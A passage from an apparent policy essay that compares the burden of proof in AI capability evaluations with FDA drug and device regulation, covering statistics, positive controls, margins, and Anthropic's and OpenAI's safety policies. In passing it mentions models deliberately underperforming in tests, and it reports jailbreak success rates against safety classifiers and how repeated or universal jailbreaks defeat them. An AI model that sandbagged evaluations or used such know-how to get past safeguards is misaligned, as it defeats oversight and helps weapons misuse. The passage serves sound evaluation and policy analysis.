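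The tests don't show whether such a model could attack a real water company, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If critics have to prove the danger, they haven't yet done so, but if the developer has to prove inability, it has failed and must rely on safeguards or some other argument. The Singapore Consensus concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, which suggests that developers will often be in this position.

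## Why showing a benefit differs from ruling out a hazard

A company can prove that a headache pill works by giving it to some patients, giving others a placebo, and showing that headaches end sooner on average with the pill. The pill can do nothing for a third of the patients and still pass. But if a developer has to prove that its model can't help anyone attack a water company, the claim is false if even one method of attack works, no matter how many others fail.

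### An average benefit and every route to harm

To prove a benefit, a developer has to find an effect in a defined group under stated conditions. It can choose both, as long as it promises nothing beyond them. To exclude a hazard, it has to make a claim about every attacker, tool and method that could be involved after release, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers can't be sure they have brought out its best performance. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

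The 5% result depended more on the test set-up than on the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, describes this problem as typical of research on AI abilities.

No test can therefore establish everything a model could ever do, but a regulator can ask the developer to prove less. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse by people, if the testers are better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, as long as nobody steals that version. The developer then has to prove something like "no amateur with $1,000 could get this help", which is still a negative claim but a limited one. Barnett and Thiergart don't think this approach works for AI that acts on its own, because it might use abilities its testers never found.

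### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers ask a model to do something dangerous 100 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The test therefore can't rule out a rate just under 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a model with that rate would succeed about 300 times in 10,000 attempts.

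Statisticians call the general version of this the rule of three. The highest success rate *p* that *n* failures in a row leave open is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate left open | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
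|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Testers need about 3,000 attempts to show that the rate is below 0.1% if no attempt succeeds, and about 4,700 if one does.

Showing a benefit can take far fewer observations than ruling out a hazard. If 50% of patients recover without a drug and 70% recover with it, a trial with about 90 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But even if none of the 90 patients on the drug has a serious reaction, the drug could still cause serious reactions in about 3% of the people who take it.

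Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It accepts 100 patients treated for a year as enough, and notes that if none has a serious reaction, there is reasonable assurance that the true yearly rate is no more than 3%. It expects about 1,500 people in total to take a drug before approval, including those treated for shorter periods. It does not expect companies to measure harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

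Regulators can tolerate that gap because a drug usually harms patients one at a time. If a drug injures 1 in 5,000 patients, doctors may notice the pattern and the FDA can act before most of the injuries happen. An AI developer can't rely on detecting a harm after release if its first occurrence might kill thousands of people.

Attackers can also keep trying. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 0.1% rate would be excellent for a drug's side effects but may be far too high for an attack that costs a few cents to repeat.

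The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the ones people will make in real life. AI tests often break both assumptions. Suppose testers record 3,000 failures by giving a model 100 puzzles 30 times each. If the model would get the same result every time it tried a given puzzle, the repeats add no information. The 3,000 failures then count as only 100 attempts, and the upper bound on its success rate is 3%, not 0.1%.

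Failures can also share a cause, such as a broken tool or a low cap on how long the model can work. Fixing the cause could turn thousands of failures into successes at once, much as Naptime's software did for GPT-4 Turbo. Another shared cause would be a model deliberately doing badly in tests. Barrett and colleagues note that if a model can do this, every statement about its ability contains an error that nobody can measure. In their robot example, the imaginary company responds with physical safeguards that work however capable the AI agent is.

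Attackers look for weaknesses rather than choosing their methods at random, and when one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that every method works once in a thousand tries, or that one method in a thousand works every time. The second is much worse, and a random sample of methods would probably miss it unless the sample was very large.

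### Who gains from a careless test

In a sloppy drug trial, patients may forget to take their pills, and clinics may enrol people who don't have the disease. Both mistakes make the drug look more like the placebo. This makes it harder for the company to prove a benefit, but easier to prove that the drug is no more harmful than a placebo.

FDA guidance on choosing control groups explains that companies trying to show a difference between treatments have an incentive to run their trials carefully, because most flaws make the difference harder to find. When a company wants to show that there is no difference of a given size, it may have a "much weaker stimulus" to do careful work. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, write that non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one, "tend to reward the careless". They imagine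 a trial so badly run that both groups contain the same mixture of patients on the new and old treatments. The results would very probably show the treatments to be equally good, even if they were not.

AI developers have similar incentives. If a test gives a coding assistant too little time or a confusing prompt, its score drops, and a company that wants to advertise the score will soon find the mistake. The same mistake in a test of cyberattack skills makes the model look safer, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

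An *insensitive* efficacy test, one that would miss a real benefit, hurts the developer. But an efficacy test can also be weak in ways that help the developer, for instance if it compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or AI translation with the work of poor human translators.

Some kinds of carelessness can also hurt a company that is trying to exclude a hazard. FDA notes that noisy measurements make the estimate less certain, so the company may be unable to exclude a difference of the size that matters. But noise only hurts the company if it has to meet a limit on that uncertainty. A developer that can report "no successes" has a reason to stop after 20 attempts. If it has to report the highest success rate consistent with its results, it would have to report 14% after 20 failures.

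### The QT study and its positive control

Drug regulators have a way to deal with these problems for at least one hazard. The heart resets itself electrically after each beat. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the QT interval runs from the start of the signal that makes the main chambers contract to the end of this reset. Some drugs lengthen the interval, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes and sometimes to sudden death. Several drugs have left the market because of this risk.

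Ruling out a rare disturbance directly could take an enormous trial. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) instead recommends a "thorough QT study", which measures the interval, corrected for heart rate, as a warning sign:

1. Researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers, including at well above the normal exposure if that is safe.
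2. For comparison, they also test a placebo and a *positive control*, which is a treatment already known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds.
3. They take ECGs at several times after the dose and calculate the average difference between the drug and the placebo at each time.
4. They take the largest of these differences and calculate a one-sided 95% confidence interval for it.
5. The study is negative if the upper end of that interval is below 10 milliseconds.

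The 10-millisecond limit is a *margin*, the size of effect that the study has to exclude. The FDA chose it because drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade. An upper bound below 10 gives reasonable assurance that the average effect is no more than about 5.

The positive control counters the incentive to run a careless study. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) requires the study to detect a statistically significant effect from the control. If careless work hides that effect, the company can't use the study to claim that its own drug is safe. The control also shouldn't be too strong, since a study that detects a very large effect might still miss one of 5 milliseconds.

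*Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* reports a study that used the antibiotic moxifloxacin as a positive control. The lower end of moxifloxacin's confidence interval was above 5 milliseconds from one to ten hours after the dose. Volanesorsen's largest average effect was 3.0 milliseconds, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.2. Taken alone, that interval excludes zero, though picking the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate an effect. Volanesorsen still passed, because the company had to rule out an effect of 10 milliseconds, not every effect.

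Companies can sometimes leave out the positive control, most simply by testing the drug at about twice the highest exposure that patients are likely to reach. If a company has neither a positive control nor reassuring laboratory and animal results, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect, though it still accepts that an upper bound below 10 milliseconds makes a true average effect of 20 milliseconds unlikely.

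In *FDA's insights*, Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025) reviewed 424 QT reports that the FDA examined between 2016 and 2024, 70 of which involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval. No drug has left the American market because of torsade since the FDA adopted the guideline, probably in part because drug companies have become better at avoiding the molecules most likely to cause it. A negative QT study does not rule out harm to the liver, and the three FDA scientists mention a concern that the focus on QT may lead companies to overlook other kinds of toxicity or abandon promising drugs.

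### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

Regulators want some harms to be counted directly. In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA told makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that the drugs did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. A drug could win approval by lowering blood sugar, but that didn't prove it was safe for the heart.

The FDA set limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of these events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among patients in the comparison group. A ratio of 1.3 means a 30% higher rate. What a company had to do depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

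| Upper end of the interval | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Generally run another trial after approval, to show that the upper end was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further heart trial |

In the lower two rows, the drug's benefits still had to outweigh its risks. The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. To prevent companies from testing only people unlikely to have heart attacks, it asked them to include older patients and patients with advanced diabetes or kidney problems.

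The stricter limit takes a lot more evidence. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart, the two groups are the same size, and the company wants an 80% chance of success. By the usual formula, it needs about 91 heart attacks or similar events across the trial to get the upper end below 1.8, and about 456 to get it below 1.3. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, the company would have to follow roughly 4,500 patients for a year to meet the looser limit and 23,000 to meet the stricter one. The FDA's two stages let patients use a drug while the company collected the rest of the evidence.

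Meeting either limit did not prove that a drug was harmless. If a million patients take a drug and 2% of them would have had an event each year without it, a ratio of 1.29 would mean 5,800 extra events a year.

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance. The draft that replaced it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explained that none of the heart trials so far had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, and that some had found a lower risk. The draft dropped the 1.8 and 1.3 limits and asked for broader safety evidence, including at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment (one patient treated for a year is one patient-year) and at least 1,200 patients who had heart disease or chronic kidney disease or were over 65.

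The FDA had reason to stop requiring the same trial for every drug, but RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that some of those trials led the agency to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of death from heart disease. A trial large enough to rule out a modest increase in heart attacks can also detect a modest decrease.

### What a margin would be for AI

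In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a margin would be the most help that a model may give an attacker. Anthropic used something like this for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the experiment, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no similar trial for any of six other developers.

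*Claude 4*, an online primer, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. That is a 2.53-fold improvement, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The company decided this was too close to the limit to rule out the hazard and gave the model stronger protections.

If Anthropic had used the FDA's approach, it wouldn't have had to decide what counted as "too close". The FDA compares its margins with the upper end of the confidence interval. With groups this small, the upper end would be above 3 on any usual reading of "plus or minus 13 points", so Opus 4 would have failed.

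Measuring improvement as a ratio also causes trouble. If the control group had scored 36%, even a perfect score from the other group would have been less than 2.8 times as high, so no model could have exceeded the limit. A developer could make a model look safer by recruiting more knowledgeable people for both groups.

Small increases in hazard can also add up if each new model is compared only with the last one. Schumi and Wittes describe a similar problem in drug trials, "biocreep", in which each new drug is nearly as good as the one before it, but after enough steps a new drug may be no better than a placebo. If each AI release is allowed to give attackers up to 20% more help than the one before, five releases could give them almost two and a half times as much help (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), even though each stayed within its margin. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as people without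 AI, would avoid this.

The hardest part is choosing the number. The FDA could base its 10-millisecond QT margin on experience with drugs that had caused torsade and drugs that hadn't. Nobody has a record of biological attacks that would show whether Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is safe and 3.5 is dangerous, so an AI margin has to rest mostly on expert judgement, with much thinner evidence than the FDA had.

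### What a positive control would be

A positive control for a hazard test would be something testers know is dangerous enough to worry about, or a harmless substitute for it. If the test doesn't detect the control, a clean result for the model means little.

In an experiment with people, the control could be a human tutor. In RAND's hacking trial, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Perhaps AI was no help with them, or perhaps eight hours was too short for novices to finish even with help. RAND could have investigated this by adding a third group tutored by a human hacker. If that group had also failed, it would have shown that the trial couldn't detect the kind of help it was meant to measure. As in a QT study, the control shouldn't be too strong. If the developer wants to rule out apprentice-level help, the tutor should be an apprentice rather than one of the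 world's best hackers.

For a model that acts alone, one team could train a copy to have a harmless skill and hide it. Another team, which doesn't know what the skill is, would then test the copy with its normal methods. If the testers missed the skill, their failure to find a dangerous one in the real model would be much weaker evidence that it has none.

*SoK* (2026), a study of security certification for ordinary products, explains that evaluators spend most of their time making bad things happen and checking that the product rejects them. They can stage some failures only on a specially modified version of the product. They also have to check the reason for a rejection, since a device that rejects a faulty security certificate with an unrelated error has not passed. AI tests need the same check, because a model that fails a hacking task when its web browser crashes may still be good at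 hacking.

A positive control shows that a test can detect the ability the control contains, but not whether it can detect abilities that nobody thought to include. With biological weapons, a realistic control would itself be dangerous, so testers would have to use a harmless substitute and assume that it resembled the dangerous one.

AI testers could also copy the FDA's alternative and test well beyond the expected exposure. Drug companies can double a patient's exposure and measure the result in the blood, but nobody knows what doubling the skill of the people prompting a model would mean. The token budget is the closest thing to a dose, because testers can set it at several times what an attacker could afford.

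### Four products under both burdens

The table shows how four products would fare. "Hazard" here means the catastrophic harms that AI developers themselves list, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Product | Must prove efficacy | Must exclude the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's benefit-fraud detector | Stopped, if the test counts false accusations | Allowed |
| Hospital sepsis predictor | Stopped, if the test covers the right hospitals | Allowed |
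| Assistant that is excellent at biology | Allowed | Stopped, unless safeguards are good enough |
| Useless novelty app | Stopped | Allowed |

Michigan's fraud detector falsely flagged more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and Raji and colleagues report that the state took two years to clear him. A requirement to prove efficacy should have stopped the system, but only if efficacy was measured with a suitable endpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would classify about 95% of all claims correctly, but it would flag 4,900 honest claims and only 1,800 fraudulent ones, so 73% of its flags would be false.

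A hazard burden limited to catastrophes would have let the system through, because it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. But a regulator could add "accusing honest people of fraud" to the list of hazards. Michigan would then have had to show that the rate of false accusations was below some margin, which is almost the same test that an efficacy burden would have required. The tests are so similar because the hazard of a product that judges people is that it judges them wrongly. Stopping this product was clearly right, whether its false accusations are called a hazard or a failure of efficacy.

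Hospitals use software to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One such predictor did poorly in a setting that its developer hadn't tested, so it might still have passed an efficacy trial in hospitals the developer chose. The trial's endpoint is also hard to choose, because a predictor could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which would help nobody. A good trial would therefore measure whether patients do better when staff receive the warnings.

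A regulator could instead name missed sepsis as a hazard and ask the developer to show that patients are no more likely to die in hospitals that use the predictor. But a predictor that every nurse ignored would pass because it would change nothing, so only the efficacy burden would keep a useless predictor out. If the software helps patients in some hospitals, limiting sales to settings like those in the trial would make more sense than a complete ban. Other hospitals could buy it once they had checked it on their own patients.

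An AI assistant that helped scientists design vaccines and plan experiments much faster would easily pass an honest efficacy trial. But if the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus, no inability argument would work, and a better efficacy result might even weaken the developer's position. Anthropic similarly writes that attackers could misuse the same capabilities that make AI promising for scientists.

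The burden of excluding hazards rightly stops the developer from releasing this assistant to everyone without safeguards. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend, since it would deprive scientists of a tool that works. The developer could still try to show that its safeguards keep attackers out, or offer the assistant only to laboratories it has vetted.

A novelty app that matches photographs of cats to Renaissance painters can't hurt anyone, and its maker could meet a hazard burden in an afternoon, provided that users can't reach the general-purpose model underneath. If the law required proof of a meaningful benefit, the app would fail. Even if amusement counted as a benefit, a $500,000 trial would cost more than the app is ever likely to earn.

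The rule that Raji and colleagues propose against products that don't work suits fraud detectors but is too strict for this app, whose customers lose a dollar and can see for themselves whether the joke is funny. If the maker started advertising the app as a way to tell whether a cat is ill, owners might put off a visit to the vet because of it, and the maker should then have to show that it works.

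## What developers must show when a hazard cannot be ruled out

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed a threshold set in the company's policy. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Anthropic's previous best model on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that it had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company "could not rule out the need" for stronger protections, so it released the model with them.

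### Two decisions under doubt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in the tools around it. If the company couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if the evidence was merely unclear.

An unproven drug cannot be sold, but Anthropic could sell Opus 4 without proving that the model lacked the hazardous capability, as long as it proved that its safeguards were good enough. If it had failed to prove that too, its policy would have required it to restrict the model, for instance by blocking more answers or, in the worst case, by withdrawing the model and offering a weaker one.

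Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on both questions. They then had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. No outsider had to agree, so Anthropic had to supply the proof and also decided whether it was good enough.

The decision was also easier because Anthropic had already decided, after its previous release, to put the stronger protections on its next top model whether or not tests showed that it needed them. It wanted them ready early and expected to learn from running them. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests cleared the model. The same precaution would have been far harder to take for a company whose safeguards were a year from completion.

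OpenAI faced a similar choice in July over ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The evidence was mixed. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. On tasks that needed less searching, it was about as good as o3. Seven outside experts found its knowledge close to a specialist's, but it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

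OpenAI's main reason was that its models had been improving in small steps, several of which could together take a model over the threshold. Drug trials have a similar problem, called "biocreep". OpenAI dealt with it by looking at the total improvement. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who accepted that the company couldn't be sure the model was dangerous, but thought that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

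### Rules for unclear evidence

Both companies responded to the doubt with caution, but Anthropic was following a published rule, while OpenAI described its caution as a choice, which it could make differently next time without breaking a promise. So far OpenAI has mostly chosen the same way. It treated GPT-5 the same way for the same reason, and in 2026 it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first of its Instant models to be classed that way.

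Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, used a buffer to deal with doubt. The company would run tests meant to give warning before a model reached a critical level of ability, and would then draw up a response plan. A buffer helps if a test slightly underestimates a model, but not if it misses most of the model's ability, as the first test of GPT-4 Turbo did.

### From fixed thresholds to strong arguments

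Anthropic's rule lasted nine more months. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and the company said it would pause if they weren't ready. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing could not support a number that precise.

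By February 2026 even the general case was becoming difficult. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they were. Its recommendations for the industry include a more demanding standard, that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly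 more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for these weapons but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic's main reason is competition. The danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast the technology advanced. Williams and Freund report a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

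The first reason describes a real problem, and drug law shows one way to solve it. A drug company that runs a proper trial does not lose its market to a rival that skips one, because the FDA requires trials from both. So the first reason supports a common rule better than it supports weakening one company's promise. Every other developer can also make the same argument about Anthropic. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but think that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

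The second reason applies to any burden of proof where the company that makes the judgement also bears the consequences of an unfavourable one. Anthropic responded by making those consequences less severe. It could instead have left them unchanged and had someone else make the judgement.

Anthropic keeps some of the old burden in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, it will delay the model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such arguments and it can't match their precautions. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

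Under the 2025 policy, a company that couldn't show that its safeguards worked had to restrict the model. In most cases, version 3.4 instead requires the company to publish its assessment of the risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk, so most of what remains is a duty to explain rather than a burden of proof. If the argument relies heavily on the risk already posed by other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve it.

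The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund reply that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But they criticise the company for letting people believe that the commitment was binding. Their view of version 3.0 was negative at first, but it improved because existing protections stayed in place and because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody will keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

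Those reports are the main thing Anthropic offered in exchange. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering threats, test results, safeguards and the overall level of risk, including for some models it uses only internally. An outside reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must have reasons to be candid. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy of the report and publishes its findings. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request one.

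### Safeguards as a claim of efficacy

When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to argue that its safeguards stop people from misusing the model. This is a claim that a product has an effect, like the claim that a pill relieves headaches, so it should be possible to test it the same way, by comparing what happens with and without the safeguards.

Such a test needs a named threat, because a safeguard, like a drug, may work for one purpose and not another. The protections on Opus 4 are meant to block long, multi-step help with weapons, especially through "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. The protections are not meant to stop someone from learning a single widely available fact. The central protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that watch conversations and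 block dangerous ones. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons, so a successful test of them would have shown nothing about the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the threshold also covered.

The endpoint is harder to choose. Companies usually count successful jailbreaks, but that count is only a surrogate for whether an attacker gets closer to a weapon. Some jailbreaks damage the model so badly that they are of little use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. Others leave more of its ability intact. Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreak severity and acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. Without a scale, a company could report a thousand trivial failures and one disastrous one as 1,001 jailbreaks, or fix the thousand trivial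 ones and claim an improvement of 99.9%.

Adding a third group to the trial that Anthropic ran on Opus 4 would give a more direct measure. People without the model scored 25%, and people with the unprotected model scored 63%. The third group would use the protected model and try to get round its safeguards. A score close to 63% would mean the safeguards were nearly useless, and a score close to 25% would mean they removed most of the model's help, at least for people of that skill with two days to spend. Distinguishing these results reliably from ones in between would require far more than ten people per group.

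The comparison with an unprotected model also works as a positive control. Attacks may fail against the protected model because the safeguards are good or because the attacks are weak. If the same attacks usually succeed once testers remove the safeguards, weak attacks can't be the whole explanation. But real attackers adapt to defences, so an attack that works on an unprotected model may still be a poor test of a protected one.

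Testers also need a reason to find failures, because careless attacks make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Anthropic addresses this with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. A bounty works only if the payment is worth the effort and reporting a jailbreak is more attractive than selling or using it.

Even a good trial result does not fully rule out the hazard, because a safeguard that stops two-thirds of attackers leaves the rest with the full model. The developer has to show both that the safeguard has a large average effect and that there is no easy way around it.

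### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against a model with the first version of them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders found one universal jailbreak.

A 95% success rate, which would be excellent for a drug that prevents infections, is less reassuring for a safeguard because a determined attacker can keep trying. With a 4.4% chance of success each time, 50 independent attempts would give the attacker about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. One success might yield only one answer, and building a weapon takes many, so the attacker would have to repeat the process for each answer and might be noticed. A universal jailbreak removes the need to start over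 because the same method works every time. The single jailbreak found through the bounty may therefore matter more than the 4.4% success rate.

Safeguards also have side effects. The first classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A developer should report how often a classifier blocks harmless requests as well as how often it misses harmful ones, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every harmful request but make the product worthless.

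The second version refused fewer harmless requests (0.05% during a month of real use) and required less additional computing (about 1%). In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

| | First classifiers | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack results | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
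| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a bug bounty | None |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 points more than before | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 198,000 attempts were almost certainly not independent. They averaged one every 31 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the same idea, and the number of different ideas matters more than the number of attempts. Even if they had been independent, one success would leave open a true rate of up to about 2.4 in 100,000. Anthropic's announcement also gives no success rate for the same attacks on an unprotected model, so the second result has a weaker comparison than the first, despite its larger total.

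Anthropic designed and reported both tests. They are decent evidence that the classifiers make misuse much harder, and weaker evidence that a skilled and patient attacker would fail.

### Filters that were not running

These tests measured efficacy, or how well the classifiers worked when they were on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that the classifiers had been off for some users. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the protections, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases too loosely to stop even an attacker with basic skills. Nobody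 noticed the problem because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic then used one of its models to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This makes it fairly unlikely that the gap led to harm, although a search by one model could have missed something.

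The gap did more damage to the safety case. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February. It has now raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, and thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of the same kind. Even a perfect laboratory test of the classifiers could not have revealed that they were off. A developer also has to show that its safeguards cover everyone who can reach the model, which is a question of effectiveness in ordinary use.

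Anthropic found and published this failure itself, which a company interested only in looking safe would not have done. thezvi (2026), who had been sceptical of the reports, now thinks they reveal a lot the company didn't have to disclose, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he worries about how thresholds change. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. In June Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it reported that its models did not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may describe the danger better, and Anthropic says that was the aim. Still, a drug company that changed its endpoint shortly before reporting a result would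 have to persuade the FDA that the result hadn't influenced the change.

Newer documents add other kinds of evidence. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and that it has set its cybersecurity classifiers cautiously enough to block some harmless work. The first statement is only as reassuring as the search behind it, which depends on how many people tried, how hard they tried, and who decided what counted as critical. Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of misuse, including biological misuse, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of it involved the company's most capable models. Such a survey resembles the monitoring of a drug after approval, and both miss problems that nobody notices.

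Outside checking remains the weakest part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to non-public material. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support that rating. The risk may still have been very low, but the review shows that a competent outsider can reject a case that the company's leaders had approved.

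The trust did not request an outside review of the August report. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check part of a draft against internal records, which took 24 minutes. It published the model's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". This was better than no check, but Mythos 5 was one of the products under review. Anthropic writes in its policy that outside bodies would ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

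## Which burden AI laws and approval proposals impose

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients talk to it by voice or text, and it tells them how to adjust their insulin under a plan set by their own doctor. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the app's maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model. The company needed the FDA's permission to sell the app for this use, so some AI products in the United States already need a regulator's permission before sale. But the FDA reviews UpDoc as a medical device, and device law usually requires a different proof than drug law does.

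### Clearance by comparison with an older device

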